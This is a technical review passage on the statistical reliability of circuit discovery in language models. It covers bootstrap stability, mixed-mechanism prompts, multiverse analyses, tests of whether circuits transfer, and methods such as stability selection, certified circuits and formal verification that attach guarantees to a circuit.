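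### Unstable edges and wrong edges

The bootstrap measures how stable a circuit is when the prompts are resampled, which is different from its FDR. An edge whose true effect is just above the margin is not spurious, but it may drop out of nearly half the circuits. If EAP overestimates an irrelevant edge on every prompt, that edge will appear in every bootstrap circuit. A search that always returned the same wrong edges would have a Jaccard index of 1 and an FDR of 100%.

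Stability also does not show whether the circuit is identifiable. When either of two heads can do the job alone, ACDC run in a fixed order removes the same head's edge every time, so its circuit is stable even though another would work as well. Noise can also make an identifiable circuit vary. Méloux and colleagues found that the Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around several values, which could reflect several valid circuits or just a few edges near the cut-off. Repeating the search with four times as many prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because it would halve the noise in every average. If the overlap stayed low, some edges would probably be tied or nearly tied.

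A better estimator can also reduce the noise. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change by its average gradient, which gives every point on the path between two inputs equal weight. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which instead weights each gradient by how much the edge's value changes at that point. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, and two edges carry x and x². The first adds its value to the output, and the second adds 1.2 times the square of its value, so patching them changes the output by 1 and 1.2. EAP-IG scores them 1 and 0.8, which reverses their order, because it gives too little weight to the end of the path, where the second edge changes fastest and its gradient is largest. CEAP scores them 1 and 1.2, which matches the effects of patching.

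Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, as in this example. A full transformer is more complicated than such a sum. They also tested four models, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. The circuits CEAP found on different sets overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found.

### Prompts that use different mechanisms

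Even a stable circuit can be misleading if the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Suppose the model relies on edge A for half the prompts and edge B for the other half, and each edge has an effect of 0.2 on its own half and none on the rest. Each edge's effect averages 0.1 across all prompts, so a search with a threshold of 0.05 keeps both. Every bootstrap dataset contains about half of each kind of prompt, so the search returns the same circuit almost every time, although the model never uses both edges on the same prompt. An edge with the same effect on only a tenth of the prompts would average 0.02, and the search would drop it every time.

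Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such mixtures deliberately. One combined addition problems with entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges and measured circuit faithfulness on each task:

| Prompts used for the search | Circuit faithfulness on addition | Circuit faithfulness on entity binding |
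| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, so it doesn't isolate either mechanism. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. This can't be detected from the mixed circuit's score, because it performs well on both tasks.

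The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so these totals are little evidence about the other tasks. Rai and colleagues allowed for sampling error in the test prompts, but not for the chance that resampling the search prompts would have produced a different circuit. The circuits' edges overlapped only somewhat less when transfer failed in both directions, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45, compared with 0.54 when it succeeded in both.

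Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before searching. It scores every edge on each prompt with EAP-IG, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each cluster. On a mixture of IOI and copying prompts in GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters, none of which mixed the two tasks. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, though the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four of these pairs. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters split the single-task datasets too finely, so the researchers had to set it to the known number of variants.

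The prompt features that separate the mechanisms differ between models. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence. One name-mover head in GPT-2 small served both name orders but received different information in each, a difference that a list of edges between components can miss. Wu and colleagues found a sharper division in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, with two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. In one case, they patched a circuit from another prompt to encourage a plural verb, and the model favoured a singular one instead.

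Differences in circuits between prompts may affect how well a model generalizes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, measured edge effects in Gemma-2-2B for each type, and correlated the edge rankings between types. The types formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the sum is the same. The link between circuit differences and accuracy is a correlation, and because the rankings include all 79,000 edges, the comparison also depends on the order of many edges that hardly matter.

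By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that controls the verb across several templates. Patching the circuit moved the model's preference 82% of the way to the target with subjects that the search had not used, and 85% of the way with new verbs. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

A circuit can also be stable because it consists of parts that the model uses for nearly everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across a task's examples but overlapped heavily with other tasks' circuits. Removing these circuits hurt performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Circuits made of individual neurons had few neurons in common from one example to the next, but removing these circuits mainly hurt performance on the intended task.

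## How far circuits change with the analyst's choices, and whether they differ in function

Resampling the prompts keeps the analyst's settings fixed. But the analyst must choose the search method, the values that removed edges carry, the output score and the cut-off, and published studies differ on each of these.

### Choices as uncounted tests

Suppose an edge has no effect on the behaviour, and an analyst runs the search under ten settings, each with a 5% chance of keeping the edge. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one search keeps it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Searches on the same prompts tend to agree, which lowers this probability, but it stays above 5% unless the settings make no difference. If the analyst publishes the best-looking circuit and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to it, the number of tests in the formula is still the number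 of edges, 32,491, so the procedure doesn't correct for the nine discarded searches.

The problem can remain even if the analyst runs only one search. Short and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that each decision in an analysis implies tests that nobody ran, and that researchers rarely correct for them. Gelman and Loken called this "invisible multiplicity". For example, an analyst may see that the KL divergence looks noisy on a sample of prompts and switch to the probability difference. On another sample, it might have looked fine and the analyst would have kept it. A 5% error rate depends on the analyst running the same test whatever the sample, so it no longer holds.

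Fixing the settings in advance removes these hidden tests, but the result still depends on which settings the analyst chose. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, measures this dependence by running every combination of defensible settings and reporting all the results.

### How the patch changes the score

Some settings change the question that a circuit answers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had disabled parts of the network in the same way. They then rescored the hand-made IOI circuit. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. To get that figure, they had replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value over other prompts. Small changes to this procedure moved the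 score:

| Change | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Patch edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, clearly so only for nodes |
| Patch at every position in the text, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average values from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of taking the percentage of the averages | Much higher |

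Whether the analyst averages before or after dividing can greatly change a circuit's score, as an invented example shows. On one prompt, the full model scores the right name 4 higher than the wrong one and the circuit scores it 3 higher, which is 75% of the full model's margin. On another, the full model's margin is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.5, which is 500%. The percentage of the averages is 3.5/4.1, or 85%, while the average of the percentages is 288%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

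Miller and colleagues also traced ACDC's poor results with corrupted values on the two compiled Tracr networks to the reference circuits. Conmy and colleagues' reference included the edges that matter with zeros. In the program that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries only positions, which zeros destroy and corrupted values preserve, so that edge matters only with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used a reference that matched the patch, ACDC and the two older pruning methods all recovered both circuits perfectly.

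A similar choice arises in language models, where the analyst can replace activations outside an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with zeros or with averages from similar sentences. With zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. The averages already preserve that behavior, so the circuit only needs the components that select the right name.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

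In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems, and a circuit might supply part of that documentation. But it would be of little use if two competent analysts with the same model and software gave different explanations.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run:

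| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Search objective, within the edge attribution family | 7 |
| Way of filling removed edges | 7 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 |
| Score for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Cut-off on that score | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven ways of filling edges use no corrupted prompt, so the choices of filling method and corrupted prompt make 22 combinations instead of 28. That gives 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches, or 18,480 specifications once the scores and cut-offs are included. Every search with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. For each of these, a rule used the score and cut-off to choose a circuit of between 10 and 10,000 edges. No circuit met the cut-off in 8,279 cases, and the other 7,561 specifications each produced a circuit.

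A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the person overseeing the system. The statement names the dominant part of the network (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). If n_c specifications out of N give statement c, the probability that two of them give different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

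This flip rate was 73.2%. It would be about 89% if nine statements were equally common. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%.

Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file at tolerance α if at least a fraction 1 − α of the specifications produce it. Even a tolerance of 20% requires 80% agreement, about twice the agreement on the most common statement. None of six versions of the statement passed. The closest had only two possible answers, and 72.9% of the specifications gave the same one.

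A statement passes this filability criterion if the results agree, even when every method makes the same mistake. A very vague statement also passes, and so does a specific one if the analyst declares only a few similar settings defensible. Mahale's protocol reduces this last risk by requiring a citation for each setting, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the analyst had listed too few.

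Standardizing a single choice left the flip rate high. Standardizing the score lowered it to 59.4%, and standardizing any other choice lowered it by at most about three percentage points. Using the same sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points. This small effect is compatible with the bootstrap results, because many edges can change without altering such a coarse statement.

### What circuit size does to the comparison

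The median pair of circuits in the grid shared 4% of its combined edges. This low figure mainly reflects the range of circuit sizes, because circuits of very different sizes cannot overlap much. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 have a Jaccard index of at most 0.001, and 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes. Mahale's counts for each size imply that about 47% of pairs could not have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

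Circuit size also affects the statements. Every circuit of 5,000 or 10,000 edges must have produced "early layers, distributed", because no other "distributed" statement was common enough to account for either group. This was the most common statement, and these 2,692 circuits accounted for 87% of its occurrences. They contain at least 15% of the network's edges, so describing them as "early" does little to locate the behaviour. A mechanism can start in early layers and finish in late ones, so "early" and "late" do not have to contradict each other, although Mahale argues that they do. A statement that names only one region will depend on which end of the mechanism the circuit covers more fully.

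To see whether the searches did better than chance, Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits. Overall, the random circuits gave more consistent statements, with a flip rate of 67.7% against 73.2%. Among circuits of the same size, the order was the opposite. Separating the pairs with the published counts shows how both can be true:

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
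| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same size | 21% | 27% | 42% |
| Different sizes | 79% | 85% | 74% |
| All | 100% | 73% | 68% |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so it always produces the same statement, whatever its exact size. Nearly half of the random circuits are this large. Discovered circuits of 1,000 or 2,000 edges are concentrated in fewer components and can produce different statements. Random circuits therefore get higher consistency scores in the pooled comparison because they lack structure. In same-size pairs, discovered circuits were more consistent up to 200 edges, but random ones were more consistent from 500 to 2,000 for the same reason.

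When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is a fairer figure than 73.2%, but the largest circuits lower it because they make up about 40% of the same-size pairs and never disagree. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, the rate is about 45%. Most of that comes from 10-edge circuits, which make up 87% of the remaining pairs.

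The discarded specifications make the results harder to generalize. The rule rejected 52% of them, and the rejections depended heavily on the score:

| Score | Share rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63% |
| Difference between the two names' raw scores | 68% |
| Sufficiency | 78% |

Comprehensiveness usually measures how much damage removing a circuit does, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Just over half of the surviving circuits came from the comprehensiveness score, although only a quarter of the grid used it. Removing ten important edges can destroy a behaviour that those edges could never produce by themselves, so many of the small circuits probably don't work alone. The smallest had an accuracy of about 51%, compared with 95% for the largest.

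The statements also depend on a map that Mahale designed by hand. Moving the boundaries between its size classes kept the flip rate between 70% and 77%, and removing the classes lowered it to 57%. The map can create differences, and it can also hide them, because two circuits with no edge in common may produce the same statement. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

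### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges also perform different computations. They varied the prompts and kept the method fixed. The copying experiment described earlier gave them 75 ACDC circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five conditions (four ranges of word frequency and a mixture) and three draws of prompts.

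The edges depended on word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency range overlapped more than two from different ranges, though the Jaccard index differed by only 0.013 to 0.032. A researcher who compared only the lists of edges might conclude that the models have a special mechanism for rare words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on prompts from the other conditions. They also ran the strict core, which contains only the edges found in all five conditions:

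| Model | Full model's accuracy | Circuit on its own condition | Circuits from other conditions | Strict core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 49% | 42% | 39% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 92% | 90% | 62% |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 96% | 95% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 98% | 88% | 86% | 12% |

On average, circuits lost only one to three percentage points when applied to another condition. The strict core did much worse, especially in the largest model. But a looser core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. An edge can therefore be missing from some circuits and still help others work. This fits what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found in small networks.

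In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rarer to more common words than the other way, which the averages don't show. Circuits found on the two ranges of rarer words scored 92% on the two ranges of more common words, about as well as the circuits found on those words. Circuits found on the more common words scored 72% on the rarer words, compared with about 83% for the circuits found on the rarer words. The circuits are therefore not fully interchangeable in this model. The rare-word circuits are larger and contain a larger share of the common-word circuits' edges than vice versa, which probably explains the gap.

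Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition raise accuracy on the other conditions almost as much as on their own, but the data do not seem to support this. In Pythia-1.4B, adding such edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others. In all five models, however, the strict core's accuracy plus the gain on the circuit's own condition equals the full circuit's accuracy to within 0.1 points. For Pythia-1.4B, that is 12.4 + 75.6 = 88.0, against 87.9 for the full circuit. This match would be a strange coincidence if they had added only the edges unique to one condition, but it would follow automatically if they had added every circuit edge outside the strict core, including edges found in two, three or four conditions. The result would then confirm that whole circuits transfer, but would provide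 little evidence about the unique edges.

Most of the unique edges are probably noise, since they rarely reappear in other draws and produce almost no correct answers by themselves.

### Could the test have found a difference?

A transfer test is useful only if it can fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A word at the start of the prompt determines whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it memorized during training. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, the rules relied on different components. Disabling the attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but not recall of memorized answers, while disabling the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect.

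The same ACDC procedure detected this in all six networks. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, slightly above the 0.14 expected by chance from their sizes. A circuit scored 99.9% on new draws for its own rule and 58% on the other rule, where it had to choose between two answers. So the procedure can detect two almost completely separate mechanisms, but this doesn't show that it would detect a model using partly different routes for rare and common words, which is more plausible in a language model.

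The transfer test on the copying task had 80% power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for circuits on their own condition. The advantage disappeared when the patch used zeros instead of corrupted values, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the corrupted values had caused it. But the larger models hardly worked with zeros, so their accuracy left little room for an advantage to appear.

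They also exchanged internal values in the full models, pasting the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with rare words into a prompt with common words. Models above 70 million parameters then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same frequency range. The exchange worked best late in the network, for example after layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. The model may already have computed its answer by then, so the result shows that it stores the answer in a similar way for both kinds of prompt, but it could still compute the answer differently for each.

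A smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement supports the main finding. Another 75 circuits differed in their edges but transferred well, and only one of the five models had an advantage on its own range that remained significant after correction for multiple tests (1.9 points). The looser core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger on this task, and the difference in direction reversed in four of the five models.

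### Keeping edges that the search did not select

All these accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, in which only the selected edges carry clean values. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, in which all of a component's outgoing edges carry clean values if at least one of them is selected, including those the search removed. In GPT-2 small, selecting one edge from a head in layer 9 would restore all 76 of that head's outgoing edges.

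In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had an accuracy of 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. The difference was 22 points in Pythia-70M. The strict core is missing many useful edges, so it has more room to improve than a complete circuit. ACDC's circuits for Pythia-1.4B already scored 88% at edge level.

Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claims about which components matter, but almost useless for claims about edges, because it restores the edges whose absence the test should detect. It also makes circuits look more alike, since it treats two circuits that select different edges from the same heads as the same circuit.

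### Interchangeable or unrelated?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits can implement the same computation. Mahale reports that the circuits in the grid are functionally uncorrelated. The two studies changed different things and also measured function differently:

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varied | Word frequency and the draw of prompts | Mainly the search objective, patch, score and cut-off |
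| Search | ACDC, one patch | Edge attribution methods, many patches |
| Circuits' accuracy | 80–97% above 70M parameters | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Main evidence about function | Average accuracy on other prompts | Agreement prompt by prompt |
| Pairs agree on | 78–93% of prompts above 70M parameters | 60% of prompts |
| Cohen's kappa | Near 0 within a range, 0.15–0.27 between ranges | 0.015 |

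Cohen's kappa measures how far two circuits agree beyond chance. If p_o is the share of prompts on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts. A kappa of 0.015 means that unrelated errors would have produced about 59.7%.

Two circuits can be equally accurate and still have a kappa of zero. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 prompts and their errors are unrelated. They agree on about 82 prompts, the number expected by chance. A test of average accuracy would not distinguish them, although each fails on prompts that the other gets right. The two headline results can therefore both be true, and the studies' kappa results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Two of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits from the same word-frequency range also had a kappa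 near zero.

That second value is suspicious. Circuits from the same range come from different draws, and each draw has its own test prompts. If the calculation paired prompts by their position in each test set, kappa would be near zero for any two circuits, even for a circuit compared with itself. Circuits from different ranges can come from the same draw and share test prompts, which would explain why their kappa was higher, although one would expect them to have less in common.

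Mahale used the same measures, but in that study the random seed changes the prompts. The paper does not state whether both circuits in a pair were scored on the same prompts. If not, with five samples and two prompt variants, only about a tenth of pairs would share their prompts, and a real kappa of 0.15 among those pairs would appear as roughly 0.015 overall. This is only a possible explanation, but it is enough to make the reported value weak evidence that the circuits work differently.

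Many of Mahale's circuits may also perform the task too poorly to reveal a common mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this problem with attribution methods on the copying task, where EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models. Poor performance cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Mahale found a low kappa even for the largest and most accurate circuits.

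The patch probably accounts for part of the real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues found all their circuits using corrupted values, and with that patch average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96%, depending on the model. When they filled the removed edges with average values instead, the range fell to 14% to 68%. With zeros, accuracy in the three largest models fell to about chance. A circuit that transfers easily from rare words to common ones can therefore fail when only the patch changes. Mahale's grid combined seven patches, which test different things, so there was no reason to expect circuits found with different patches to be interchangeable.

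Neither study tested whether different methods find interchangeable circuits when the question stays the same. Such a test would need to take circuits of similar size that all work well under one patch and score them on the same new prompts. Low agreement beyond chance in that test would be much stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a low Jaccard index or the kappa of 0.015.

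## Methods that attach a guarantee to a circuit

Measures of overlap and agreement show how much circuits vary, but they do not limit the number of mistakes in any one circuit. A few methods come with a formal guarantee, but it often covers something other than whether the edges are real. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, still lists multiple-testing frameworks for circuit validation as future work.

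### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeping whatever it selects in at least a share π of the runs. For a circuit, the analyst would search about 100 random halves of the prompts and keep the edges with an inclusion frequency of at least π. If each search keeps q of the p edges on average, the expected number of spurious edges in the final circuit satisfies

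E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

For GPT-2 small, p is 32,491. With q = 500 and π = 0.9, the bound is 250,000/(0.8 × 32,491), or about 10 spurious edges.

This bound comes from repeatedly splitting the prompts into two halves and searching each half. If a search keeps a spurious edge with probability θ, both searches keep it with probability θ². An edge that survives 90% of all searches must survive both searches in at least 80% of the splits. The share of splits in which a spurious edge survives both averages θ², so by Markov's inequality it reaches 0.8 with probability at most θ²/0.8. If spurious edges are no more likely to survive than the average edge, θ is at most 500/32,491, or 1.5%. Each spurious edge then has at most a 0.03% chance of entering the final circuit, so across 32,491 edges the expected number of spurious ones in the circuit is at most 9.6.

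| Edges kept per search (q) | Spurious edges expected, at most | Largest possible final circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 68 | 0.18 | 75 |
| 161 | 1.0 | 178 |
| 500 | 9.6 | 555 |
| 1,041 | 42 | 1,156 |

The guarantee in the first row also limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. The bound limits the number of spurious edges, not the false discovery rate (FDR). Ten spurious edges are 2% of a 500-edge circuit but 20% of a 50-edge circuit.

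The theorem covers any selection method applied to independent data, so it applies to circuit searches if its two other conditions hold. The search must do no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The selection of null edges must also be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. Exchangeability implies that every null edge has the same θ.

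Edges almost certainly fail this condition. With ACDC, a null edge into a connected head is more likely to be kept than one into a disconnected head. If EAP overestimated the effects of the same 100 null edges on every prompt, every search could keep all of them, and the circuit would then have 100 spurious edges despite a bound of 10.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may violate exchangeability, but report that the bound held up well in their examples. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, but also reports that the bound was reliable for the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero. The paper predicts worse error control when a method selects variables in groups, because larger groups of null variables are generally more likely to be selected. A circuit search that connects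 or disconnects whole heads is similar to this kind of group selection.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, draw the halves in complementary pairs. They avoid assuming exchangeability by bounding the number of kept variables that a single search would rarely select. In the example above, the circuit would contain, on average, at most 9.6 edges that a search on half the prompts keeps no more than 1.5% of the time. The bound does not cover an edge that EAP always overestimates. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that a variable with an above-average selection probability is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable if the variable is correlated with a real signal, but less so if its score is a bad estimate of its patching effect.

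Shah and Samworth also bound the number of missed variables, but only for values of π below one half, so no value of π provides both bounds. Among edges with selection probabilities above 90%, for example, the final circuit with π = 0.25 would miss at most a fifth as many as a single search on half the prompts would.

The amount of computation depends on the search method. EAP averages a score over prompts, so the analyst can store each prompt's scores and recombine them with almost no extra computation. ACDC has to rerun the whole search each time. Bhaskar and colleagues measured 5.2 hours for one ACDC search on 200 prompts, so 100 searches would take about three weeks.

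### Varying the thresholds instead of the prompts

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, borrows the counting from stability selection but applies it to pruning settings. The method starts from an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes are mostly learned features of the model and the edges carry estimated direct effects. It prunes this graph under several pairs of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges, and sorts the edges into three tiers:

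- Core edges survive every setting.
- Contingent edges survive at least half of the settings, but not all.
- Noise edges survive fewer than half.

Parekh combines strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds, and vice versa. If each setting were instead stricter than the one before, the core would be the circuit from the strictest setting.

Parekh tested short factual prompts, 50 on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B. The core was about one-fortieth the size of the union of all the circuits, and with nine settings it reportedly retained 81% of the graph's total edge weight on Gemma and 89% on Llama. I would not rely on those percentages, because the reported score cannot be the share of weight that the paper defines. A random fortieth of the union should carry about 2.5% of its weight, yet the core failed to beat random sets of its own size on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts.

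A patching experiment is more convincing. Parekh copied the core features' values from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average shift over 20 prompts was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random features and 1.6 for features of similar influence. The result supports the choice of features but does not test individual edges.

Parekh states that the inclusion frequency has no formal FDR guarantee, because the settings are fixed and not exchangeable. All the settings also prune the same graph, so an error in an edge's estimated effect recurs in every one. The tiers mostly reflect estimated strength. Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survived only one, so a "noise" edge may be real but weak. The method adds only 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time needed to build the graph.

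### Certifying decisions against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask how many prompts someone could change without changing the circuit. Their method deletes each prompt with probability d, searches the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the search keeps an edge in clearly more than a share γ of the runs, the edge is certified in. If it leaves the edge out that often, the edge is certified out. Otherwise the method abstains, and the edge does not enter the circuit. The certificate covers up to

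r = ⌊log(1.5 − γ) / log d⌋

edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt.

If r prompts change, the random deletions remove all of them with probability dʳ, and the search then runs on the same prompts as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change an edge's inclusion probability by at most 1 − dʳ. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.95, nine edits can lower it from 0.90 to no lower than 0.53, so the search would still keep the edge more often than not.

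The proof therefore shows that the majority vote on each certified edge stays the same. It does not establish the paper's stronger theorem, which states that the certified decision stays the same. At an inclusion probability of 0.53, the method would abstain on the edited dataset and drop the edge, so the certified circuit can change.

Anani and colleagues describe a Bonferroni correction over all edges, so the 99.9% confidence level means that random sampling is unlikely to have led to a wrong decision about any edge's inclusion probability. It is not the probability that the circuit has no spurious edges, since an edge that the search wrongly keeps every time is easily certified.

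Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task. Both kinds of circuit reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same type:

| Task | Edges kept by EAP-IG | Edges certified in | Certified edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
| IOI with longer prompts | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |

On prompts with added distractions, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% on the longer IOI task and hardly changed on the others. The comparison favours the certified circuits, because the researchers chose the best of nine combinations of γ and d for each test.

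The certificate for 50 edits covers half the dataset, but it uses d = 0.99. At that setting, a run keeps one of the 100 prompts on average, and 37% of runs keep none. An edge can then exceed γ = 0.9 only if the search also returns it for an empty dataset. If the program redraws empty datasets, the formula no longer applies exactly.

For the image classifier ResNet-101, storing each image's scores cut the time for 1,000 searches from 1,007 seconds to 2.4 seconds. A single search took 1.0 second. ACDC could not use this shortcut.

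### Verifying a circuit over continuous ranges

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification, which proves limits on a network's output for every input in a region. The paper defines two guarantees. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input within a set distance of the given examples. It is patching-robust if its output on those examples stays within δ of the full network's when the removed components take any values that some input in a chosen region could produce. To check either property, the method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

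They compared a greedy search that tests sampled inputs with one that verifies every removal. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other image datasets:

| Dataset | Circuit size, sampled | Input-robust, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
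| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were robust, and they were only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a second. In a separate experiment, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or average values were robust.

Verification can also provide guarantees about superfluous components. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four forms of minimality, using a toy network that combines six components by exclusive or. The components output v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0, so the network outputs x₂.

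| Form | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is necessary | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The second example is not subset-minimal, because v₂ and v₃ cancel out and a search could remove them together. Even requiring subset-minimality leaves five possible circuits here: v₁ alone, or one of v₂ and v₃ paired with one of v₄ and v₅.

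A single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit if the criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Opposing edges can violate this in ordinary searches. Hadad and colleagues prove that input and patching robustness together are monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region must be one that a single input there could produce. A component added to the circuit then takes a value that verification has already covered.

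The second condition is hard to meet. A network computes its second layer from its first, so there is usually no single input that would produce both the first-layer values from one image and the second-layer values from another. The argument would hold again if every patched component could vary independently over a wide enough range, but this would make the test stricter and probably the circuits larger.

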